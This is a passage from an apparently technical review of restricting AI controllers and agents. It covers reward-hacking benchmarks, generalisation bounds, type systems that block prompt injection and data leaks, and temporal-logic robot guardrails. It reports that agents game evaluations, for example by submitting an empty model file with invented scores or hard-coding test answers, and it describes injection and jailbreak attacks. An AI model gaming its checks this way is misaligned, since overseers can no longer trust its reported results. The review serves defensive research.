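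All 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder versions of the tasks that offered the same opportunities to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise found that most models hacked more as tasks got harder. These results are a reason for caution about restrictions that make honest work harder. If a designer removes a useful tool but overlooks an exploit, the exploit becomes relatively more attractive. Adding tools is also risky. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) points out that an agent with a search engine can influence the information that determines its reward, and calls the resulting failures "tool-call hacking".

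Asking agents to do valid work is a weaker measure than removing files they could exploit, because they can ignore the instruction. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. A prompt that asked for valid work lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The two benchmarks use different tasks and definitions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

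### Programs that exploit their evaluators

A search over programs can hack a reward as readily as a neural network can. The evolved radio is an example in hardware. In software, the humanoid program of Ahmed and colleagues collected most of its reward by standing upright. Limiting the language the programs are written in helps against some kinds of exploit much more than others.

Some exploits interfere with the evaluation or take advantage of how it works. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, found that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented scores. In another example, which Thaman reconstructed from recurring patterns, an agent had to write a program to sort documents into categories. The visible tests used five files, so the agent wrote a table of those five file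 names and their answers. The program passed every test but scored zero on 200 new documents.

A small language can stop a program from reading the checker and adapting to it, and from using file names to look up answers. A limit on program length also makes it harder to store a long list of answers. The designer can often identify in advance the files and functions that the evaluation depends on, and leave them out of the language.

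The humanoid exploited the reward by standing upright, using the same motor commands it would have used to walk. Removing those commands to block the exploit would also have prevented it from walking. Only a better reward, or a restriction designed by someone who had foreseen the problem, would have helped.

Programs that fit the particular tests too closely fall between these cases. *EliteTable* (2026) searches for control programs by rewriting their structure and constants, and scores them on fixed sets of episodes. It warns that the results do not establish how the programs would do on other episodes. A constant that happens to suit the test episodes looks like any other constant, so neither the grammar nor a reader is likely to rule it out.

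Evolutionary search can also make a single exploit much more damaging, because it builds new programs from the highest-scoring ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one hack with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its descendants fill the population and the rest of the search is wasted. In the paper's system, Vesper, a separate agent reads each successful program and keeps suspected hacks from being used as parents.

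*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems altered to make cheating possible, detects hacks with hidden tests, language models as judges, checks for edited test files, and human review. It finds that the best automated method depends on whether the aim is to limit the damage from hacking or to find every instance. Hidden tests would catch the table of file names immediately, but they would miss the humanoid if they used the same faulty reward.

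## Behaviour in conditions not seen in training

A search that scores programs on a fixed set of episodes can return one that works only on those episodes. Supporters of small languages argue that a short program is less prone to this than a large network, and therefore safer in conditions not seen in training. They can cite a theorem about small hypothesis classes and a set of racing experiments. The theorem is sound, but it does not explain the experimental results, and later work traced much of the programs' advantage to other causes.

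### The bound for a finite class

Suppose a learner picks a controller from a finite class H, and the controller never fails in n environments drawn independently from the same source. A controller that fails in more than a share ε of environments passes all n tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The class contains at most |H| such controllers, so the chance that any of them passes is below |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, the chosen controller's failure rate is at most

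$$\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a million programs, 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the bound is (13.8 + 4.6)/1,000, or 1.8%. The learner can use the same 1,000 environments to choose the program, because the bound holds for every program in the class at once.

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 1,000 environments, the formula gives a limit of about 22,000, which is useless because the rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing the limit back down to 1.8% would take about 1.2 billion environments.

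Programs with adjustable numbers fall between these cases. Ten 32-bit constants add 222 to the logarithm, which raises the limit to about 23% before counting the choice of program structure. Restricting each constant to 1,000 values lowers the limit to about 7%, so rounding a program's constants helps here, although it does little against reward hacking.

The bound cannot explain the racing results, however, because Verma and colleagues synthesised each program on a single track. With one track (n = 1), the formula exceeds 1 for any class of three or more programs, at any confidence level.

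It also applies only to environments drawn from the same source as the tests, so a thousand trips without failure along dry corridors are no evidence of how the controller will behave in wet ones.

A designer also doesn't need a small class to get a guarantee of this kind. If the controller is fixed before the test, |H| is 1, and 1,000 fresh environments without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.46%, whatever the controller's size. A designer with only 1,000 environments could train a network on half of them and test it on the rest. If it passes all 500 tests, the bound is 0.92%, about half the figure for the million programs. A designer who tests ten networks and keeps one that passes must set |H| to 10, which changes the bound little. A small class is most useful when environments are too scarce to hold any back for testing.

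### Guarantees for neural controllers

Neural controllers can also get a guarantee from their training environments alone. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted a bound from the theory of prediction, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner returns a probability distribution P over controllers, and the robot draws a controller from it. With confidence 1 − δ,

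$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \;\le\; C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

C_S is the average cost in N training environments, and C_D is the expected cost in new ones from the same source. P₀ is the prior, a distribution that the designer chooses before seeing any data. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far P is from P₀. If the prior is uniform over a million programs and the learner settles on one, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 as before. For a network, the divergence depends on how far training moves the weights from the prior, so even a large network can have a small one.

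Majumdar and colleagues first tried a class of 50 simple steering rules for a vehicle driving among obstacles. With 100 training courses, the bound guaranteed a success rate of 82.2%, and the actual rate was about 91.3%. They then trained a neural network to choose how a robot arm should grasp an object. With 2,000 training objects, the guarantee was 70.6%, and the arm picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. That held-out test would by itself support a guarantee of about 79%, so here too it gives a higher guarantee than the bound, though it requires 1,000 more objects.

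These are average success rates. A guarantee of 70.6% allows almost three failures in ten, which may be tolerable when a robot drops a mug but not when a car leaves the road.

The prior is a soft preference of the kind Wilson recommends, so a badly chosen prior weakens the guarantee but rules nothing out. For the grasping network, the prior favoured grasps near the object's centre. Majumdar and colleagues suggest building a physics model or an existing controller into the prior.

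The bound can also be extended to test environments that differ from the training ones, provided the designer can limit the KL divergence between the two sources. In the paper's example, the average radius of the new obstacles was 11 cm larger. With 5,000 training courses, the guarantee was 93.0% for courses like the training ones and 80.3% for any source within the stated limit. The extended bound can therefore cover a change in how often known hazards occur. But if the new source can produce something that never occurs in training, such as a new kind of hazard, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

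### Racing on unfamiliar tracks

The best-known evidence for programs comes from the race-car study. Verma and colleagues tested each program that NDPS had learned, and each neural driver, on two new tracks of similar difficulty to its training track. The programs finished on all four new tracks, while the neural drivers crashed on every one after 1.6 to 3.2 km.

In another test they made the engine-speed and track-position sensors unreliable, so that a reading was sometimes blank. They chose these two because the programs depend on them. The table gives the distance each driver covered before crashing:

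| Track and chance of a blocked reading | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1, 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1, 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg, 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg, 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The programs got much further, although the choice of sensors was unfavourable to them. They still crashed every time, so the result shows how quickly control breaks down, not whether a car can drive safely without its sensors. Blocking the 27 sensors that the programs never read cannot change their output, so those sensors need no test.

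The 2019 follow-up had less clear-cut results. On tracks not used in training, PROPEL's programs crashed significantly less often than the neural drivers, and decision trees learned by the same method came in between. However, Verma and colleagues wrote that PROPEL's ability to generalise "still leaves much room for improvement".

### Networks trained to drive cautiously

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the 2018 programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly, which makes sharp turns easier. To test this, they changed the reward for the neural drivers and left the sensors alone. The reward at each step is

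$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward is V(β − |d|), so with β = 1 driving faster pays whenever d is below 1. With β = 0.5, it pays only when d is below 0.5, and the driver has a reason to slow down as it drifts from the centre.

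Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 cautious networks on CG-Speedway-1 and 15 on Aalborg, each from a different random seed. They compared these with the 2018 results, which came from three models of each kind:

| Track | Network, original reward | Program | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:01 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
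| CG Track 2 | crashed | 1:40 | 1:48 | 10 of the 13 |
| E-Road | crashed | 1:51 | 1:54 | 9 of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:49 | 2:38 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | crashed | 3:16 | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | crashed | 3:19 | 2:46 | all 4 |

Most networks that learned their training track could therefore also drive on the new ones, with success rates between 69% and 100%. On Ruudskogen they were also 33 seconds a lap faster than the program. A neural driver can generalise here if its reward does not push it to drive as fast as one particular track allows.

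The cautious networks were unreliable, though. More than half never learned to complete a lap of the training track, but a designer would notice that immediately and discard them. The four that mastered CG-Speedway-1 and then failed on E-Road are more worrying, because they had passed the obvious test. The perfect result on Aalborg comes from only four networks. Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat the test with blocked sensors, so the programs may still perform better than the networks in that condition.

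They also conjecture that the programs would no longer generalise if the search could optimise them better for the training track. Results from PROPEL give this some support, since its initial program, which drove slowly, never crashed, while the faster programs it learned in the same language crashed in some runs. If the conjecture is right, the programs were safe partly because the search was weak, and a stronger search could make them less safe. A designer who wants slow driving would do better to limit the speed directly.

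### Observing less

The explanation was different in the Karel grid world. Earlier researchers had trained controllers on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 squares and tested them on grids of 100 × 100. Their programs, found by a search system called LEAPS, could sense only the neighbouring squares and any marker underfoot, while one of the neural controllers they compared with LEAPS received the whole grid as input.

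Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the same four yes-or-no readings that the programs had, plus its own last action. Without the last action, an agent going up a staircase can get exactly the same readings as one going down. The table gives average scores on the large grids, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Controller | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
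| LEAPS program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent network, nearby squares | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Simple network, nearby squares and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The simple network's figures are averages over 30 seeds, and the others are averages over five. The simple network solved four of the five tasks on every seed and did better than the LEAPS programs on two of them. On Harvester it scored only 0.59 on the small grid and almost nothing on the large one. The recurrent network, which has a built-in memory, also received only nearby readings and mostly failed, so success required a network that was easy to train as well as limited observations.

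The simple network transfers so well because every input it receives on a larger grid is one it could have met in training. Four yes-or-no readings and five possible last actions make 80 combinations, whatever the size of the grid. This limit on its inputs also makes its hypothesis space finite. However many weights it has, the network can represent at most 5⁸⁰ deterministic rules. The natural logarithm of that number is 129, so 1,000 failure-free environments would limit the failure rate to about 13%. The restriction on what the controller could observe was the one that mattered, and a designer can impose it on a network as easily as on a program.

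Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of this effect. Their example is the children's game of "hot and cold" on an endless grid, where the player learns only whether the last step led closer to the goal. A player who memorises the best move for each square doesn't know how to move on squares outside those practised, while one who remembers only the last few moves and answers can start at any distance from the goal.

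They call a group of situations that the controller treats alike an abstract state. Under simplifying assumptions, their bound on lost performance includes a term for unfamiliar situations,

$$\frac{m-1}{T+m-1}$$

for m abstract states and T steps of training. With 1,000 steps, it is 0.07 for 80 abstract states and 0.91 for 10,000. Another term shrinks as m grows, because a controller that lumps too many situations together cannot represent the right behaviour. The total is therefore U-shaped, with the best result at an intermediate number of states. In the hot-and-cold game, remembering only the last one or two steps gave much worse results than remembering four.

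This trade-off matters for safety because a designer has to decide which facts the controller can ignore. The delivery cart would do better in a new building if it ignored the colour of the corridor walls. Ignoring people would help it generalise in the same statistical sense, but it would then run people over wherever it was used.

### A parking task with mixed results

On a third benchmark, neither kind of controller did well. A car has to get out of a parking space between two other cars, with a gap of 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The programs were small state machines that switch between steering commands when a distance or angle crosses a threshold. Rajabpour and colleagues tested 30 of them and 15 networks from 100 starting positions each:

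| | Programs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, test gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Controllers with a perfect score, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Controllers with a perfect score, test gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The programs and networks had about the same average success in the test. The perfect scores are more informative for a designer choosing a controller to deploy. All six networks that never failed in training failed somewhere in the test, while two programs had perfect scores in both settings. Two programs are very few, but this is the best evidence in the comparison that good training results can be a more reliable guide for a program than for a network.

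A revised version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, appeared in 2026 ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training conditions). It argues that neural controllers can match or outperform programs on these benchmarks, and proposes two conditions for generalising. The class must contain a controller that generalises, and the search must be able to find it. In the racing and Karel tasks, the classes of programs and neural networks both contained good controllers, and the changes to the reward and observations helped training find the neural ones. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) similarly reports that neural policies for planning problems generalised almost as well as those from combinatorial methods, which can produce policies that are provably correct for every instance of a problem. The remaining failures came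 mostly from limits on what the type of network could express. Neither condition concerns the size of the class, and a constraint that shrinks the class can remove the only controller that generalises.

### Tasks that need an algorithm

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to win on tasks that require a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which networks have trouble learning to imitate. They propose SparseMaze as a test, a maze with corridors two squares wide, where following a wall is no longer a reliable strategy. A recurrent network averaged 0.09 on 20 × 20 mazes and 0.11 on 100 × 100 mazes over 30 seeds. FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, scored a perfect 1.00 on both sizes. After 21 rounds it had produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores a maze outwards from the start and uses a queue to track where to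 look next.

The comparison has the kind of flaw that the same paper criticises in earlier work. The paper describes a problem in which the agent can sense only the squares around it, but the winning program reads the complete map of walls and the position of the goal. It plans a route before moving, so it never has to explore. The result also comes from a single run, and the program is in Python, so the experiment is not evidence for small languages.

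Other work better supports the underlying idea. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested language models on finding shortest paths. The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed when the paths got longer. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not extend this limit, and extra computation at run time did not overcome it. A loop in a program repeats the same step exactly, however long the path is. A language model may therefore be more reliable on long problems if it writes the search program once than if it works out each route itself.

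Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better-controlled comparison in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*. OpenAI's Codex read the source code of each simulated environment and wrote control programs, which received the same observations as the neural controllers when they ran. The programs beat standard reinforcement learning without a world model on 15 of 16 tasks. In a grid-world task that tests memory, Codex needed an average of 1,221 steps of experience to reach an 80% success rate, while two neural methods did not reach that rate in 10 million steps.

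The programs did worse where control has to be precise and continuous. Working from recorded data, they averaged 59.9 on simulated walking and running robots, against 80.6 for the best neural method, and 17.4 against 34.8 on robot hand tasks. These tests used new random seeds in the same environments, so they measure skill more than behaviour in new conditions. Codex also wasn't restricted to a small language. It learned from the simulator's code, so any mistake in that code about how a real machine behaves could end up in the program.

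## Typed languages for agents built on language models

Codex wrote its control programs in an ordinary programming language, but a bad program could do no harm outside a simulator. Many agents now write programs that read a company's files, send messages or move money. The language model behind such an agent may write a harmful program by mistake, or because someone has planted instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. As with the race car, a designer can respond by restricting the language in which the agent writes. Here the languages, Haskell and Scala, are large, and the restriction comes from their type systems, the rules a compiler uses to check that the parts of a program fit together before the program runs.

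### Three ways to build a bibliography

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses the example of an agent that searches the literature and writes a bibliography file. The programmer wants every entry to come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. The agent also needs to sort and filter what it finds, for instance to pick the earliest paper on a topic.

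With an open interpreter, the agent can write any program. It can fetch fifty entries and select the earliest in a line or two of code, but it can also call the standard file-writing function with an entry that the model made up.

A fixed list of tools prevents this if one tool fetches an entry from DBLP and writes it to the file in a single step, so that every entry is genuine. However, the agent can no longer compute with the results, so the model has to read the entries itself to find the earliest.

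The third option is a typed language. In ELBA, a system that Zhou and colleagues built in Haskell, the agent writes programs around three library functions, which search DBLP, fetch an entry, and append an entry to the file. The fetching function returns each entry in a wrapper called `Trusted`, and the appending function accepts only wrapped entries. The agent can sort and compare entries, but it cannot pass off its own text as an entry from DBLP because the library hides the code that creates wrappers.

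In a test on 100 topics, none of the ELBA agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI. A conventional agent using the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The conventional agent wrote its citations from web searches and memory, so the test does not separate the effect of the types from the effect of copying entries from a good database. The fixed tool would presumably have made no errors either. None of these designs checks that a paper is relevant to the topic.

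### Pure functions, effect types and permission tokens

In most programming languages, a function's type describes its inputs and output. For example, a function that measures the length of a text takes a string and returns an integer. The type doesn't cover anything else the function does, such as deleting a file. Programmers call these other actions effects, and they call a function without effects pure.

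Haskell records effects in a program's type. A program of type `Int` computes an integer and does nothing else. One that also reads a file or uses the network has type `IO Int`, as does any larger integer program that runs it. Zhou and colleagues describe a public calculator whose agent must return an `Int`. If a user asks it to delete the server's files and then compute a factorial, the model may write a program that does both, but the compiler rejects it because its type is `IO Int`.

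A programmer can also define narrower effect types. The bibliography agent must produce a program of type `BibIO`, which allows no effects except the three library functions. The standard file-writing function has type `IO`, so the program cannot call it.

A permission token, which security researchers call a capability, is a program value that grants access to one resource, such as a folder or a network address. Code can use the resource only if it holds the token, and it cannot make a token for itself. To read a file in ELBA, a program needs a token for a folder that contains the file. Having the file's path as text is not enough.

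TACIT, which Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, combines the two ideas by recording tokens in types. It uses an experimental feature of Scala 3. If `f` is the token for a file, a function that writes a string to that file has the type

```
String ->{f} Unit
```

`Unit` means that the function returns no useful value, and the braces list the tokens the function holds. A function with no tokens is pure, and its type has no braces. The compiler infers these lists.

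### Why a leaking program fails to compile

Suppose a company uses a cloud-hosted model to manage its documents but does not want the text of its contracts to leave the building. TACIT treats the cloud model as a possible attacker. In simplified notation, the agent submits this program:

```
contract = readClassified("contract.txt")
contract.map(text => network.send(text))
```

The compiler rejects it for the following reasons:

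1. `readClassified` returns the text in a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. The agent has no operation that takes the text out, and printing the wrapper produces only asterisks.
2. The program can work on the text only through `map`, which applies a function to it and puts the result in a new wrapper. `map` accepts only pure functions.
3. The function in this program uses the network token, so the compiler gives it the type `String ->{network} Unit`.
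4. `map` requires an empty list of tokens and this list contains `network`. The compiler reports a type mismatch, and no part of the program runs.

Replacing `network.send(text)` with `text.length` makes the program pure, so it compiles. The length stays in a wrapper too.

Obvious workarounds fail for similar reasons. The function inside `map` cannot request a new network token, because requesting one is an effect. A program cannot keep a token after its permission ends, because the compiler rejects any result whose type mentions that token. Scala has features that override the type system, so TACIT compiles agents' code in a "safe mode" that excludes them.

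The agent can still get a contract summarised. Its program passes the wrapped text to a second, locally run model that the company trusts, and the summary comes back wrapped. The user sees it on a channel that the agent cannot read.

### TACIT's trials

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets, such as access keys and confidential documents. They ran 131 trials for each model and setting. In 120 of them, an ordinary task came with one of ten planted injections. In the other 11, the user's own request was an attempt to get at the secrets, either openly or under a pretext. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret reached the agent's output:

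| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed protection, all trials | 100% | 100% |
| No typed protection, all trials | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| No typed protection, injections only | 100% | 97.5% |
| No typed protection, malicious requests only | 81.8% | 27.3% |

Like the shields' zero violations, the perfect scores mainly confirm that the software works. Without the types, Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injections and leaked secrets in only two trials, while MiniMax leaked them in 11. The types therefore improved Sonnet's results only slightly, but they made the result independent of the choice of model.

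The agents also completed more of the ordinary tasks with typed protection. Sonnet's completion rate rose from 83.3% to 99.2%, and MiniMax's from 88.3% to 90.0%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's gap is partly an artefact of their set-up, because Sonnet often ran out of turns or time, or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They then measured whether writing typed Scala makes agents worse at standard benchmarks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with Scala than with conventional tools. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it, a difference of five issues that could easily be chance. Compiler errors caused little trouble, since at most 7.9% of the programs on τ²-bench needed another attempt.

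These scores measure how much performance agents lose by using the language, but not how much they would lose under a strict policy. The τ²-bench agents received customer records as ordinary data, without wrappers they would have had to work around.

### The cost of a strict policy

ELBA's evaluation does include that drawback. For this test, Zhou and colleagues used LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels each running computation with who may see the data and which sources have influenced it. Once a computation has read an outside web page, its label includes that page, and LIO stops it from doing anything that requires the user's authority. LIO makes this check while the program runs, so the compiler does only part of the checking. An agent can avoid this restriction by having a subagent read the page and return a sealed answer.

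The tasks came from the team-chat part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on simulated applications. It combines 21 user tasks with five attacks, which makes 105 pairs. Four recent models resisted all the standard attacks even with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. They changed the software so that a subagent that met an injection received only the attacker's text and treated it as its instructions. Seven rounds of the 105 pairs gave 735 trials per model:

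| | Policies on | Policies off |
|---|---|---|
| Injections resisted, of 735 | 735 for every model | 425 to 621 |
| Tasks completed, of 735 | 294 to 351 | 494 to 558 |

The policies stopped every attack, but each model completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks. The policies were the main reason, since even without attacks the models completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with policies on and 14 to 18 with them off. A strict policy blocks some legitimate tasks because they look the same as attacks. For example, if a user asks the agent to invite a colleague whose address is on a web page, outside text has to influence a privileged action.

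Current models already resist the standard attacks, which weakens the case for strict policies that also block useful work. But Zhou and colleagues point out that attackers adapt, and that GPT-Red, an automated attack system from OpenAI, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. They also suggest using strict policies to let permitted actions through automatically and refer the rest to a person. That would recover much of the lost work, although people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

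### Comparison with CaMeL

Both teams compare their systems with CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Before it sees any outside data, one language model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts facts such as an email address. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function allows or denies the call.

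Planted text can change the address that the second model extracts, but it cannot add a step to the plan. A policy can then block payments to an address that came from an untrusted source.

CaMeL makes these checks as the plan runs, while TACIT makes most of them beforehand. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that Python programs are hard to check in advance because a variable's type can change during a run and a program can inspect itself. CaMeL's plan also cannot adapt to what the agent reads, whereas agents in TACIT and ELBA can look at one result before writing the next program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose less performance as models get better at planning.

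It is hard to say which system completes the most tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, with policies on and no attack, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the 21 team-chat tasks and ELBA 8 to 10, although ELBA took about three times as long. Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with older models on the same tasks under attack. It scored 40.0% and 47.6%, below the published CaMeL scores they quote, 48.6% and 68.6%. Those CaMeL scores are much closer to the 52% to 80% that Zhou and colleagues measured under attack with CaMeL's policies off than to the 21% to 29% they measured with the policies on, so the two comparisons may have used different settings.

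### What the guarantees exclude

Odersky and colleagues say that their types do not make an agent competent and that "the agent may still produce wrong results." For example, in one AgentDojo trial, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted praise for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the planted praise to the user, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring, since their policy allows reviews to reach the user, but a user might well act on such a recommendation.

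Timing is also excluded. A program could take longer when a classified text has some property, so an observer who timed the program would learn one bit about the text. The leak is small, but an agent could repeat it by running many programs.

The types constrain only Scala code. If the agent starts an external program, "the static guarantee degrades to that of the underlying allowlist", the list of approved commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend approving only specific, safe commands and adding a sandbox to limit which files and network addresses the whole process can reach.

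Some library code needs features that safe mode forbids. A cache, for instance, has to store earlier results in a variable that the type system does not track. A programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe` so that the compiler accepts it, but "it is the programmer's responsibility to verify safety." If the marked code also wrote its results to a file, agents could leak data through a function that the compiler treats as pure. The type system also cannot check that the trusted local model keeps no text from one request to the next.

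The core of Scala's token tracking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own proof. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the host language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for programs that call agents. They replace each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the type of its answer and runs it. The result is a normal program in the host language, so the language's guarantees apply. The theorem describes behaviour as a sequence of tool calls, so it too leaves out timing. It also adds nothing to the host language's guarantees. ELBA's folder tokens, for example, still depend on a run-time check that a path does not lead out of the folder through a link.

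### Who writes the policy

In TACIT, a person decides which folders count as classified. If someone saves a password outside those folders, the compiler treats it as an ordinary string and lets the agent send it anywhere the agent may send data. The password's safety then depends on the model, as it did in the trials without typed protection, so those trials indicate what to expect.

The shared part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each of the two τ²-bench applications needed a few hundred more. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents could help write this code and people could review it before use, which would make the reviewers the last check on the policy.

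A policy that checks one call at a time can miss a dangerous sequence, as with the pump that gave a safe dose every hour. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by adding temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, to CaMeL. Before a plan runs, their software converts it into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends a description of it to the model, which tries to repair the plan. In one test, they wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, and one plan that broke each rule. Their software caught all seven violations, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this result because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express.

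One of those rules is meant to require human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, but its formula requires only that the plan has already called the function that requests approval. The researchers' example of a safe plan calls this function and disconnects the computer on the next line. Unless the function halts the plan until someone approves, the agent could disconnect the computer even after a refusal without breaking the rule.

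In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, a language model can also derive rules from the user's request. The model chooses from ten fixed forms, such as "b only after a", and ordinary code translates its choice into logic. This prevents malformed rules, but the model can still produce a well-formed rule that is wrong.

### Robots under temporal-logic limits

Language models and similar networks now steer robots, and designers use temporal logic to limit where the robots go and the order in which they do things. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and eventually visit the break room. Signal temporal logic adds distances and time limits, and gives each rule a robustness score, which is the margin by which the robot keeps or breaks it.

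One way to enforce such rules is constrained decoding. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a scored list, and software can force it to follow a grammar by removing the tokens that would break it. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, in *SafeDec*, apply this to robots whose networks choose movements in the same way. For each possible movement, a simple motion model predicts where the robot would end up. The hard version of the method masks any movement that would break a rule. The soft version only adjusts the scores:

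$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha \rho_i}$$

Here z_i is the network's score for movement i, ρ_i is the robustness after that movement, and α and β set the strength of the adjustment. A risky movement gets a smaller bonus but remains possible.

An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025), tested three navigation networks in simulated homes, with results averaged over 200 runs. The robots had to find an object without entering certain forbidden areas of one square metre. The ranges below cover the three networks:

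| Method | Runs that kept the rule | Runs that found the object |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 72% to 77% | 82% to 82.5% |
| Replace unsafe movements with a turn on the spot | 100% | 72% to 78.5% |
| Hard decoding | 100% | 72.5% to 81% |
| Soft decoding | 83% to 93% | 76% to 83.5% |

Hard decoding produced more runs that were both safe and successful for every network. The rates for the three networks were 72.5%, 81% and 78.5% with hard decoding, and at most 72%, 75.5% and 77% without restrictions. Hard decoding lowered the overall success rate by up to 10 points, but comparing on that rate alone is unfair because some of the unrestricted robots may have reached the object by crossing a forbidden area.

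The guarantee holds only under the assumed motion model. It also requires rules written by roboticists and accurate knowledge of the robot's position. When the researchers added small random errors to the predicted movements, the robots followed the rules only slightly less often.

Many tasks need constraints beyond forbidden areas. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) lists tasks with a fixed sequence, deadlines and conditions that must hold throughout. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses signal temporal logic for robots that handle objects in several stages, and reports 80% safe success across 49 task-constraint combinations. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues that physical limits are not enough, because an action can be physically safe but wrong for the situation.

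RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), starts with general rules in plain English, such as not harming anyone. A language model separate from the one that plans the robot's actions applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes them as temporal-logic formulas. This second model is not given the user's messages. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it breaks them.

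The researchers tested RoboGuard with prompts designed to make a robot misbehave. The strongest attack led to unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When attackers could see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks with RoboGuard running.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures came from wrong or missing formulas. These rates therefore roughly measure how often the second model failed to specify safety correctly under attack. In some tests, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The formulas also cover only what is on the map, so RoboGuard cannot write a rule to protect a particular person until the robot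 has detected them.

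## Stronger learners and the pressure to widen the limits

A limit that holds against today's learners may have to hold against much better ones within a few years. A stronger learner can strain the limit by searching the same hypothesis space more thoroughly, and a more ambitious user can strain it by asking for a larger space. A valid proof about every controller in a class still holds when the search improves, but it does not cover controllers added to the class later.

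### A better search of the same space

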